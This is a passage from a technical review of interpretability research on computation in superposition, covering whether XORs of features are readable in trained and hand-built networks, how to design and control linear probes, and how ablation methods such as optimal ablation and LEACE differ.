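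Another reason for caution is that weights can also be written so that the XOR does not come free. In the sparse construction, each input has its own random set of neurons, and any two sets overlap enough to provide an AND. Adler and Shavit call this design "input channels". In their alternative, "output channels", each AND that the task requires has a random set of neurons, connected only to that AND's two inputs. Suppose the task requires a AND b and c AND d, and each AND has about ten of the layer's 1,000 neurons. The two sets then share 0.1 neurons on average, so usually none. When only b and c are on, no neuron has two active inputs, so every neuron outputs zero, as it does when only b is on. The AND of b and c therefore cannot be read from the layer, and neither can their XOR, even if the network carries the inputs past the layer.

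Both designs compute the required ANDs, so a network can perform its task with or without free XORs. Whether it has them depends on how it shares its neurons. According to Adler and Shavit, output channels work best for inputs that appear in few ANDs, and input channels for those that appear in many. If training favours the same division, free XORs should occur mainly between features that many computations share. In a language model, "not" could well be such a feature, but "Alice" at the start of a sentence is a less obvious candidate.

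## Do trained networks resemble the hand-built ones?

Some hand-written layers compute the XOR of two bits without being designed to, and others don't, so these constructions can explain a trained network only if training produces something similar. Researchers have compared trained and hand-written weights on several small tasks, and how similar they are depends on the task and on how training penalises errors. One network that seemed to compute in superposition turned out to be doing something else.

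### A trained solution to Universal-AND

In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained one ReLU layer with a linear readout to output the AND of every pair of bits. His standard network had 1,000 neurons and 100 input bits, exactly three of which were on at a time. For any given pair, both bits are off in 94 per cent of inputs and both are on in only 0.06 per cent, so a network could score well by always answering zero. To prevent this, Newgas weighted the errors so that the three cases (both bits on, one on and neither on) counted equally. He also used weight decay, which penalises large weights.

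After training, every neuron had a substantial weight on every input and contributed to every output, so training had not found the sparse construction, in which most of the first layer's weights are zero. Each neuron's weights took only two values, one positive and one negative, in no discernible pattern.

The four types of neuron in the previous section come from this circuit, with typical weights of 0.1 and −0.25. That section's AND readout adds the averages of types A and C and subtracts those of B1 and B2. It also works when a third input is active, because the averages cancel in pairs whenever a or b is off, regardless of which other inputs are on.

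### Why training preferred dense weights

Newgas gives two reasons why training would produce this circuit rather than the sparse one. Weight decay penalises a few large weights more than many small ones. The dense circuit also averages over all 1,000 neurons for every pair, compared with about ten in the sparse example of the previous section, although each dense neuron is noisier. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error scales as s²/d in the dense circuit and as s/(√d (log m)²) in the sparse one, where s is the number of active inputs, d the number of neurons and m the number of inputs. By this estimate, the dense circuit has the smaller error variance when s grows more slowly than √d/(log m)².

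That estimate applies to very large layers and cannot settle the case he trained. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, √d/(log m)² is about 1.5, which is less than the three active inputs. With the same form of readout for both designs and the three cases counted equally, the dense weights give a mean squared error of about 0.005. Weights of 0 and 1 with a bias of −1 give about 0.011 at best, when each neuron connects to between a fifth and a quarter of the inputs. These two figures are calculated from the weights and do not appear in the paper. They show that the dense circuit has about half the error at this size.

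The advantage disappears as more inputs are active at once. The other active inputs shift a neuron's total by a random amount that grows with the square root of their number. With eight others on, the typical shift is about 0.43, which is more than the 0.35 difference between a positive and a negative weight. As the shift grows, the four types respond more alike, and the readout has to magnify small differences between them. This helps explain why Newgas's narrow networks began to stop using the circuit at about ten active inputs. Some just added the two bits, and others kept their first-layer weights near their random starting values and relied on the readout.

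### What Newgas tested and what he inferred about XOR

Newgas offers the circuit as an answer to the XOR puzzle. The circuit makes every function of two bits readable, but reading an XOR takes larger weights than reading a basic feature. He thinks this is why probes often still work when the data changes, even when XORs are readable.

His experiments covered the AND readouts, a range of widths and sparsities, and networks with a frozen random first layer. The XOR readout is inferred from the circuit without accounting for the other active inputs, and it applies only to pairs whose AND the network was trained to compute.

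Newgas did not test his more interesting claim about unrewarded features. He suggested that if a layer has to compute ANDs within each of two separate sets of inputs, training might still spread both computations over all the neurons, because averaging over more neurons reduces the error. XORs between the two sets would then be readable, although no output needs them. But training could also give each set its own neurons, in which case those XORs would not be readable. An experiment could decide between these possibilities by training on two sets of 50 inputs and probing only for XORs of pairs with one input from each set.

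Other evidence suggests that training does not always produce dense sharing. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and colleagues trained two-layer networks on formulas made of ANDs of pairs and found output channels, which they identified from the signs of the learned weights. Unlike dense sharing, this design usually does not supply unrewarded XORs. A likely reason for the different results is that Newgas rewarded every pair, which leaves little to gain from dedicating neurons to particular pairs.

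### A network that seemed to compute in superposition

A different toy model shows how easily researchers can mistake something else for computation in superposition. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) used it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network had 100 inputs, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1, but only 50 ReLU neurons. For each input x, it had to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carried the inputs past the neurons, so the neurons only had to supply the 100 ReLUs.

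The obvious way to use 50 neurons is to compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the others. When an ignored input is active, the average loss is 1/6, the mean of ReLU(x)² for x between −1 and 1. Averaged over all 100 features, the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 and treated all 100 features similarly. This looked like strong evidence that 50 neurons were computing 100 nonlinear functions.

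Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The original network first spread its 100 inputs over 1,000 dimensions, using fixed random directions, and at the end read them back along the same directions. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but they typically overlap by about 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivered each input together with small amounts of the other 99, which the target did not contain. To get the right output, the neurons had to correct these leaks as well as compute the ReLUs. Algebraically, training the original network is equivalent to training a plain layer of 50 neurons on the target

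y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M describes the corrections.

With the plain layer, Bhagat and colleagues could change M without changing anything else. When they set it to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. When they used random matrices instead, the loss fell as the entries grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose again.

The mixing itself was the source of the advantage, and did not just help training find a good solution that the network could then keep without it. When the researchers took a network trained with M and continued training it on the clean target, its loss immediately went back to the level of the obvious solution.

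The learned weights were also evidence of M's role. The neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions in which M has its largest eigenvalues, roughly those in which the correction is largest and positive. Weights the researchers derived from M alone, without training, also beat the obvious solution for some sizes of M. But they did not match the trained network's loss and were less sparse than its weights, so part of the mechanism is still unexplained.

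Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs without error bars. A later replication with ten random starts, described below, confirmed the central result that without the mixing, and with the usual squared-error loss, the network computes only half the functions.

The original evidence had two weaknesses that also matter in a search for unrewarded features. First, a loss below the baseline showed that a network had found something useful, but not what it had found. In this case the architecture had changed the task, so training rewarded the neurons for a computation that the researchers had not intended. Second, the experiment evaluated each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. Bhagat and colleagues tested every network at many sparsities and found two separate solutions. Networks trained on sparse inputs represented all the features at about 70 per cent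 strength, while those trained on dense inputs represented half the features with one neuron each and almost ignored the rest. In the original measurements, these two solutions had looked like one smooth curve.

### Changing the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained the network to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead of the average squared error. Suppose one network is perfect on half its outputs and wrong by 1 on the others, while a second is wrong by 0.7 on all of them. Their average squared errors are almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.49. Their average fourth powers are 0.50 and 0.24, so the new loss clearly favours the second network, which spreads its errors evenly.

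The network again had 100 inputs and 50 neurons, with two inputs active on average. To measure how evenly it spread its errors across features, the researchers used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the errors divided by their mean. If half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors, the coefficient is 1. Under squared error it was 0.999. Under every higher power they tried, from 2.5 to 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it varied by no more than 0.003 between random starts.

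A network that ignored every input would also spread its errors evenly, so an even spread does not show that the trained network computed well. The trained network cannot have ignored its inputs, because the obvious solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times as high. With the mixing gone, this improvement must come from neurons that serve several features.

Each feature had large positive weights, averaging 0.34, on five to seven neurons, and weights close to −0.02 on all the others. The researchers call these five to seven neurons the feature's codeword. Each neuron was in the codewords of 10 to 12 features. The output weights were almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse (the matrix that comes closest to undoing another matrix) of the input weights, so the network read each feature from roughly the same neurons that encoded it.

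To check that the codewords identify the features, the researchers ran a codeword swap test. They recorded the neuron outputs that one feature produced and moved those values onto the codeword neurons of another feature. In every pair with codewords of equal length, the network's largest output was then the one for the second feature. So the answer depends on which neurons are active, and the exact sizes of their outputs matter little. The researchers tested only one active feature at a time, so the results do not show how well the network separates several.

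A stricter test replaces the learned weights with simple ones. The researchers described the whole network with three numbers: the input weight inside a codeword, the input weight outside it, and the scale of the pseudoinverse used as the readout. They tried this with the learned codewords and with codewords generated by a program.

| Codewords and weights | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
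|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Learned codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords, even use of neurons, overlaps minimised | 1.12 |
| Random codewords, overlaps minimised | 1.36 |
| Designed codewords, even use of neurons | 1.67 |
| Random codewords | 1.90 |
| Half the features exact, a constant offset for the rest | about 26 |
| Half the features exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |
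| Random network | about 56 |

The best designed code does as well as the learned one, so it doesn't matter which particular neurons training assigned to each feature. A code does well when its codewords overlap little and use the neurons evenly. The remaining 12 or 13 per cent comes from details that the three numbers don't capture. For example, neurons in more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the large weights.

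The network is less accurate than its low relative loss may suggest. Its outputs are only about 81 per cent as large as they should be. When a feature is active, some of its signal leaks through shared neurons into the outputs of inactive features. The network limits this leakage by shrinking all its outputs.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim regard their network as an example of the sparse random codes in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. About one input weight in nine is large, so their network is much closer to that construction than Newgas's is. The resemblance is only partial because the theorem concerns ANDs of bits, while their network computes a ReLU of each continuous input separately. Computation in superposition does not always require a higher power of the error, since Newgas's networks shared their neurons under a loss based on squared error, though on a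 different task and with far more neurons.

### How to test a hand-built explanation

These experiments suggest a general procedure. A researcher first writes weights that solve the task, then works out what traces the same mechanism would leave in a trained network's weights or mistakes, and looks for them. Finally, the researcher replaces the trained weights with the constructed ones and compares the loss with that of the trained network and of networks that cannot use the mechanism.

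Solving the same task does not show that a trained network resembles a hand-built one, as an informal study of names illustrates. Two researchers wrote a six-neuron network to decide whether a first name and a last name belong to the same famous athlete, using eight athletes who share no names. Each neuron responds when both names come from its list of four athletes, and each athlete is on exactly three neurons' lists. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons and "Peyton Ruth" only two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the real pair from the false one.

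When the researchers trained a network of the same size, only a couple of its neurons worked this way. The others formed pairs of neurons that used subtraction. In its pure form, this method gives each first name a different number and the matching last name the negative of that number, so the sum is zero only for a real pair of names. Two neurons, one for positive sums and one for negative, can then detect any number of false pairs. The researchers had not thought of this method until they examined the trained network.

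The method a network uses also determines which unrewarded features it has, and two networks that give identical answers can differ in these features. The task is only to judge whether the pair is real, so identifying the athlete is unrewarded. In the first solution, each athlete activates a different set of three neurons, so a probe could identify the athlete. In the pure subtraction method, both neurons output zero for every real pair, and no probe on them could distinguish the athletes in those pairs.

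A trained network's mistakes can provide a more specific test of whether it resembles a hand-built one than its weights can. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a small network to take a few tokens from a large vocabulary and assign equal probability to each of them and none to the rest. Gibson's hand-built network copies a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items belong to a set. Each token is assigned a random group of neurons. The hidden layer marks every neuron in the groups of the given tokens, and the network accepts any token whose whole group is marked. It never misses a given token, but it sometimes accepts a wrong one because the given tokens' groups together include all of that token's neurons.

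The trained network had two clearly separated kinds of weights, and the pattern of large weights in the input layer matched the pattern in the output layer perfectly. It also made the predicted mistakes. When it gave a wrong token about as much probability as the right ones, the other tokens' groups completely covered that token's group of neurons. Tokens with one neuron uncovered received much less probability. An explanation that predicts which inputs will cause an error is less likely to fit by accident than one that predicts only a low loss. But Gibson could not fully explain why the probabilities of the right tokens were so nearly equal.

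Some signatures are uninformative because random weights have them too. When 100 features share 50 dimensions, a linear readout cannot avoid interference, and the theoretical minimum for its average squared size is about 0.01. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks. Those trained on fourth-power loss came within 0.02 per cent of this minimum, while those trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times as much interference. Random codes of the same kind come within 0.05 per cent of the minimum, so closeness to it does not show what training achieved, though the comparison between the two losses is still informative.

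Hand-built and trained networks may improve with size at similar rates, but this is also weak evidence that they resemble each other. In another informal project, researchers wrote the weights by hand for networks that memorise random facts. The number of facts stored grew with network width at nearly the same rate as in trained networks, but the hand-written networks stored only about a tenth as many.

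### Does sharing neurons make XOR readable?

The fourth-power network shares neurons heavily, so it is a useful test of the idea that XORs come from shared neurons. Its published average weights allow a rough prediction. Suppose two inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1 and no other input is active. A neuron in both codewords adds the two inputs without reaching its threshold, so its response is linear and does not help to read their XOR. A neuron in a's codeword but not b's outputs 0.34 when only a is on and 0.32 when both are on. This difference, about 6 per cent of the signal for a, is the only nonlinear trace of the pair. A probe might find the XOR without noise, but its margin would be very small.

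When a is the only active input, a type B1 neuron in Newgas's circuit outputs 0.15. Turning on b as well pushes the neuron below its threshold, so it outputs nothing. Both networks use shared neurons, but the XOR is easy to read only in this one. This calculation suggests that an XOR becomes prominent when one feature switches a neuron's response to another on or off, which sharing alone does not guarantee. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not look for XORs, but comparing a linear probe on their network with one on an untrained copy would test this prediction.

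## When does a successful probe mean something?

Suppose a linear probe for the XOR of two inputs is right 90 per cent of the time. On some datasets that would be strong evidence of a nonlinear computation, but on others a probe that can read only the two inputs would be right more often.

### Balancing the four cases

When a and b are each on half the time, a probe can score at most 75 per cent without the XOR, which it can reach by computing OR. Noise in the activations does not raise this ceiling if it is symmetric and equally large for all four combinations of a and b. A score slightly above 75 per cent may still be luck. With 600 test examples, about the number Marks had, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so a score of 77 per cent is very weak evidence of the XOR.

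The ceiling rises quickly as the bits become rarer.

| How often each bit is on | Score for always answering "off" | Score for OR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 68% | 96% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 99.75% |

Many of the small networks in this work have sparse inputs, so a researcher who probes them on ordinary training inputs could get 99 per cent accuracy even if the network doesn't compute XOR. The researcher can avoid this by using a probing dataset with equal numbers of the four combinations of the two bits, in which all the other bits are on as often as in training. If each bit is on 5 per cent of the time, it takes about 400,000 random inputs to get 1,000 with both on, but in an artificial task the researcher can set the two bits directly.

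The probe's training data need the same balance as its test data. In sparse inputs, both features are rarely on together, so getting that case right barely reduces the training loss. The probe may therefore learn OR and score 75 per cent on a balanced test even if the XOR is readable. It also helps to report accuracy separately for each of the four input combinations, because the average doesn't show that a probe for OR scores 100 per cent on three of them and 0 per cent when both features are on.

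### Splitting the data

Some of Marks's probes on the shuffled copy of LLaMA-2-13B scored well below 50 per cent. A probe that has learned nothing should score about 50 per cent, so these probes must have learned a pattern that was systematically wrong for the test sentences.

This can happen when someone splits a small, balanced dataset into training and test sets. Suppose it contains ten sentences about India, five true and five false, and eight of them go into the training set. If those eight include all five true ones, the probe learns to associate "India" with "true". The two test sentences are both false, so the probe mislabels them. Any chance imbalance in the training set leaves the opposite imbalance in the test set. Marks gave this explanation for the low scores.

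Pairing sentences can cause the same error in a stronger form. Each of Marks's statements had a negated partner that began with the same name, so the XOR of has_alice and has_not always differs between partners. If the researcher assigns 20 per cent of sentences to the test set at random, four out of five test sentences have their partner in the training set. A probe that could only recognise the partner and repeat its answer would be wrong on all of those and guess on the rest, scoring 10 per cent. The XOR of has_not and label is the same for both partners, so the same useless probe would score 90 per cent on it. This false success is more dangerous than the false failure because researchers are less likely to question it.

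Keeping both partners in the same set, training or test, removes this problem. More data also helps, and Marks repeated the experiment on 10,000 inputs built from random text. A commenter suggested drawing the training and test sets independently, with replacement, which removes the opposite imbalances but lets some sentences appear in both sets. With 20 free bits, there are over a million inputs, so a researcher can draw two large sets that hardly overlap.

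Very small networks have a different problem. A network with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, too few for a separate test set, and a probe can often fit any labels at all to so few points. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* explains the relevant result, Cover's theorem, which limits how many ways of labelling m points in n dimensions a linear probe can reproduce. The limit is

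2 · [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n)],

where C(m−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m − 1. For four points in a plane this gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. For 16 points in 15 dimensions it gives all 65,536. A hidden layer of 15 neurons could therefore make every function of four bits readable, including a list of coin tosses.

According to *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016), a linear probe in n dimensions can almost certainly fit random labels when there are clearly fewer than 2n points, and almost certainly cannot when there are clearly more. Marks's 2,400 training sentences in 5,120 dimensions are well below that threshold, so perfect accuracy on the training set means nothing, and only accuracy on new sentences counts.

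### Controls

Even with balanced data and a clean split, the probe may succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Four controls check for the main ones.

| Run the same probe on | A high score suggests that |
|---|---|
| the raw input | the feature was readable before the network did anything |
| the activations, with random labels | the probe is memorising, or the split leaks |
| an untrained network | the architecture and random weights are enough |
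| the trained network with shuffled weights | the sizes of the trained weights are enough, whatever their arrangement |

A probe on a network's activations should be compared with a probe on the raw input, which may already make the feature easy to detect. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes an error that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder can identify objects from the activity of the retina, but that does not mean the retina recognises objects. The irrelevant letter c in the strings of Ravichander and colleagues shows why the comparison is needed. A probe detected the letter with 90.3 per cent accuracy, and it would pass a random-label control because it really was reading the letter from the activations. But whether a string contains a c is a simple threshold on the number of c's, so a linear probe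 on the input could find it too. Even when the researchers trained the network to hide the letter from one classifier, a new classifier still found it at least 94 per cent of the time.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the word vectors of ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its context. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only get these tags right by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

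| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The probe with a hidden layer scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but could memorise nearly anything, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. This is another reason to use linear probes for XOR, besides the risk that a more powerful probe computes the XOR itself.

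Two papers criticise the random-tag control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table solves the random-tag task without learning any parameters, so the task doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read from a randomly initialised model, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

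In an XOR experiment, giving each input its own random label detects leaks, but memorising those labels doesn't help the probe on new inputs. A researcher could instead give a random label to each of the 32 combinations of five other bits, so that the same combinations and labels recur in the test. If a linear probe reads these labels about as well as it reads the XOR, the layer makes most functions of its inputs readable, and its XORs need no special explanation.

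A probe can pass the random-label control by detecting a feature that the network already had before training. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* proves that a single nonlinear layer with random weights, if it is wide enough, will probably make certain kinds of data linearly separable, including XOR data.

In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) show how misleading probe results can be without this control. They studied SynFlowNet, a network that designs candidate drugs by combining purchasable ingredients through known chemical reactions. Training rewarded it for molecules with a high drug-likeness score. They collected its activations for 32,054 molecules and fitted linear probes for eleven properties, including size, polarity and drug-likeness. Many of the probes scored highly, and probes fitted to random labels did no better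 than chance, so the probes were not memorising.

The same analysis was then repeated on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Every score was within 0.036 of the trained network's score. For drug-likeness, which training had rewarded, the probe explained 58.6 per cent of the variance in the trained network and 58.1 per cent in the untrained one. For molecular size, the probe did slightly better on the untrained network. The probes were picking up information from the description of the molecule, which both networks received and passed through the same architecture.

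Training had clearly changed something, since only the trained network could generate high-scoring molecules, but the probes could not detect the change. A S and colleagues used only one random initialisation, which matters little here because the differences were so small. In a search for XORs, where scores may lie just above 75 per cent, scores could vary between random initialisations by more than the effect. Small networks need little compute, so a researcher can compare dozens of trained networks with dozens of untrained ones.

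The same study also shows that the choice of data split affects the controls. A probe given standard chemical measurements, without any network, explained 61.2 per cent of the variance in drug-likeness, more than the trained network. When the test molecules shared no core structure with the training molecules, this fell to 56.8 per cent, while the network's score barely changed. The network then seemed to add information beyond these measurements, but the comparison with the untrained network on the original split casts doubt on whether that advantage came from training.

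If an XOR is just as readable from an untrained network, this control rules out training as the cause, but the XOR is still present and may still be an unrewarded feature. Equal scores also don't mean that two networks represent a feature in the same way. Linear probes identified parts of speech with 96.6 per cent accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent from an untrained version, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained version relied more on recognising individual words.

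Training changes both the sizes and the arrangement of a network's weights, and the sizes affect which neurons cross their thresholds. An untrained network therefore differs from a trained one in both respects. Shuffling the trained weights, as Marks did, changes only the arrangement.

The two kinds of randomised network can lead to different conclusions. Newgas's circuit, for example, depends on the two values its weights take, not on a particular arrangement of them. Shuffling the weights would produce another network of the same kind, and a new probe could probably read XORs from it about as well. Someone who ran only this control might conclude that training had contributed nothing, even though training produced the two values that make the circuit work.

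### Measures other than accuracy

A probe that is always right may be reading a prominent feature or a faint one. For two binary features, a researcher can measure the difference without fitting a probe. Average the activations separately in each of the four cases, and call the averages m₀₀, m₀₁, m₁₀ and m₁₁. Then compute

d = (m₀₁ + m₁₀ − m₀₀ − m₁₁) / 4.

If d is zero, the four averages form a parallelogram, and no linear probe can separate them by XOR, just as none can for the corners of a square. The squared length of d is the variance that the XOR accounts for when the four cases are equally common. The corresponding vector for a is (m₁₀ + m₁₁ − m₀₀ − m₀₁)/4. In the example with four types of neuron, when no other inputs are on, a and b each account for about 45 per cent of the variance and their XOR for about 11 per cent.

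This reverses the usual direction of probing. Ivanova and colleagues distinguish decoders, which predict a feature from the activations, from encoders, which predict the activations from features and so measure how much of the activity each feature explains. A decoder can find a feature that explains almost none of the activity. With real data, noise gives d a small nonzero length even when the activations contain no XOR, so the researcher should compare its length with the length found after shuffling the labels.

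**Margin** is the distance from the probe's boundary to the nearest example. In the same four-type example, the widest possible margin for the XOR is about 49 per cent of the widest for *a*. Both probes would be perfectly accurate without noise, but the XOR probe would start to fail first as noise increased. Multiplying all the activations by ten multiplies every margin by ten, so a margin is only meaningful relative to something such as the margin for a basic feature in the same activations or the size of the noise.

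Probes can need fewer examples on a trained network than on an untrained one, even if they do equally well on both with plenty of data. Hewitt and Liang report that Zhang and Bowman found this with parts of speech. Probes given a full training set were almost equally accurate on trained and untrained networks, but with fewer examples they were significantly more accurate on the trained ones. Plotting accuracy against sample size, say from 100 to 100,000 examples, would show whether training made an XOR easier to find. It would also help distinguish an XOR that is absent from one that is too faint to find with a small dataset.

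**Transfer** measures whether a probe still works when another feature changes. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of a probe that is trained to tell red circles from red triangles, then tested on blue ones. The probe transfers well if the activations represent shape in the same direction for both colours. Marks expected salient XORs to make a probe for the basic feature a fail this test when b changes between training and testing.

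Researchers can also test whether an XOR probe transfers by training it with a third feature off and testing it with that feature on. The feature that changes has to be a third one because, if the training data instead leaves out the case where both of the XOR's inputs are on, OR fits the other three cases perfectly, and the probe may get every both-on example wrong. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* used a measure of this kind on recordings from animals for which an XOR predicted reward. Transfer of the XOR increased strongly as the animals learned, though signals related to movement or expected reward could have contributed.

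That result is weak evidence that a rewarded XOR tends to acquire a stable direction. An XOR that arises from interference might transfer less well because it depends more on which other features are active. But poor transfer would be only suggestive, because shared neurons may respond to a and b in much the same way whether c is on or off.

### Counting what is separable

A probe for one XOR cannot show whether that XOR is special. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used a broader measure on neurons recorded from monkeys. Their task had eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. They fitted a linear decoder to each division and averaged the accuracies to get a measure called the shattering dimensionality. Most of the 35 divisions have no natural name, so the measure does not depend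 on which features the experimenter thought of.

Two bits give only four conditions, which can be divided equally in three ways: by a, by b and by their XOR. The measure therefore adds little to an ordinary XOR probe. Three bits give eight conditions and 35 equal divisions. A linear probe on the bits themselves can make seven of these. Three are splits by a single bit, and four are splits by majority vote, with some bits possibly reversed. The remaining 28 need a nonlinear computation, and only four of them are XORs, one for each pair of bits and one for all three.

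This helps explain why an XOR is readable. If probes can make all 35 divisions, the network has probably just spread the eight conditions out in many dimensions, as random mixing can do. If probes can make the original seven and the three pairwise XORs but few others, the network is doing something more specific. A commenter on Marks's post noted that if the four cases lie in a plane, making XOR readable always makes some other function of the two bits unreadable. With a third dimension, all 16 functions can be readable.

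With a third dimension, a network can also have readable XORs and still have probes that transfer. Bernardi and colleagues found that the monkeys' neurons, and simulated networks, could support both many divisions and good transfer. They describe a geometry that allows this, a square with its corners moved out of the plane. In a square with sides of length 1, raising the corner where a and b are both on by any height h above zero makes the XOR readable. A probe for a, trained with b on and with its boundary halfway between the two corners, still works with b off as long as h is less than 1. A probe trained with b off works with b on at any height. Accuracy on the XOR is perfect whether h is 0.01 or 0.9, so a researcher cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the XOR will disrupt other probes.

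### How many XORs can be readable at once?

XORs of larger groups of features may be unreadable even when probes succeed for every pair. A commenter on Marks's post used a theorem of Forster's to prove a limit that applies to every network, trained or not.

With n independent bits, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs and 2ⁿ XORs, counting the single bits and the empty subset. Consider a table with a row for each input and a column for each XOR, where an entry is +1 if the XOR is true and −1 if it is false. If linear probes on d activations can read every column, the table of their scores must have the same signs as this table. Each score is a weighted sum of the d activations plus a constant, so the table of scores has rank at most d + 1.

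The sign-rank of a table is the lowest rank of any table with the same pattern of signs. Forster proved that the sign-rank of a square table of +1s and −1s is at least the number of rows divided by the largest factor by which the table, used as a matrix, can stretch a vector. Here the columns are perpendicular to each other and have length 2^(n/2), so the matrix stretches every vector by exactly that factor. The sign-rank is therefore at least 2ⁿ / 2^(n/2) = 2^(n/2).

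Probes need at least about 5,793 dimensions to read all the XORs of 25 independent bits, more than the 5,120 in LLaMA-2-13B's residual stream. For 24 bits the bound is 4,096, so the proof does not rule out reading them all. The proof requires the probes to be right on every combination of the bits, but it ignores noise, so in practice the limit is probably reached with far fewer bits.

The bound does not rule out reading the XORs of small groups of bits. Twenty-five bits form 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three, and 5,120 dimensions are enough to give each of these XORs, and each single bit, its own direction. They are not enough for the 12,650 groups of four, though a threshold could still read XORs whose directions overlap. A researcher who finds that every pairwise XOR in a small network is readable can therefore still learn something by probing for groups of three, because this theorem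 does not predict the result.

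## What does removing components show?

Two different removal experiments can help show whether a network uses an XOR and which of its parts produce it, neither of which a probe can show. In a direction-removal test, the researcher deletes the direction of a XOR b from the activations and measures the loss. If the loss rises, the network probably uses the XOR. In an ablate-then-probe test, which was Hoagy's third proposal, the researcher disables the neurons or attention heads that compute a, then trains a new probe for a XOR b on what remains. If the XOR disappears along with a, it may have been a by-product of computing a.

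Neither test's result implies the other's. Later layers may use a feature that is only a by-product of other computations, and a network may compute an XOR in dedicated neurons without using it.

### What to put in a component's place

To disable a neuron, the researcher overwrites its output with another value. Projection and LEACE change the whole activation vector instead.

| Operation | What it does | What it leaves behind or adds |
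|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | sets the output to 0 | a value the network may never produce by itself |
| Mean ablation | uses the average output over many inputs | a value that may suit some inputs better than others |
| Resample ablation | uses the output for another random input | a realistic value that describes the wrong input |
| Optimal ablation | uses the constant that gives the lowest loss | as little misleading information as a constant can carry |
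| Projection | subtracts the part of the activations along one direction | information about the feature in other directions |
| LEACE | makes the smallest linear change that defeats every linear probe | information that only a nonlinear step can read |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 when a is on and 3 when a is off. Setting it to 0 makes every input look like an extreme case of "off". *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts such replacements on a scale where 1 is the neuron's normal value for an input, −1 is its value for a matching input with the opposite label, and 0 is halfway between. Zeroing the example neuron gives −4 for inputs with a on and +4 for inputs with a off. Mean ablation gives 0 on this scale if a is on half the time. If a is on 90 per cent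 of the time, the mean is 4.8, which gives 0.8 for inputs with a on and −0.8 for inputs with a off, close to the value for the opposite label.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from removing a component into deletion, which is the loss of the information it carried, and spoofing, which is the harm done when its replacement misleads the rest of the network. To minimise spoofing, their optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No other replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower loss, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average loss cannot be lower than that of the best constant. Any extra damage from another such method is therefore spoofing. When GPT-2 small had to complete sentences with the right name, the damage from optimal ablation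 for the median component was 11 per cent of the damage from zeroing, 18 per cent of that from resampling and 33 per cent of that from mean ablation.

Optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with a constant, is close to the uninformative replacement that Hoagy suggested as an alternative to zeroing. In a network with one hidden layer, however, the choice of constant doesn't affect an ablate-then-probe test, because the ablated neuron adds the same amount to the probe's sum for every input, and a retrained probe can correct for that.

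### Removing a direction

After a researcher projects out a probe's direction, a new probe can often still find the feature. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. The vector to remove is therefore δ, the difference between the average activations with the feature on and off. It need not point the same way as the probe's weights. Mean projection removes everything along δ. LEACE makes a smaller change, which for an on-off feature comes down to

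x → x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · δ)] δ,

where μ is the average activation and w holds the weights of the best linear regression for the feature. The method measures the feature along w but subtracts along δ.

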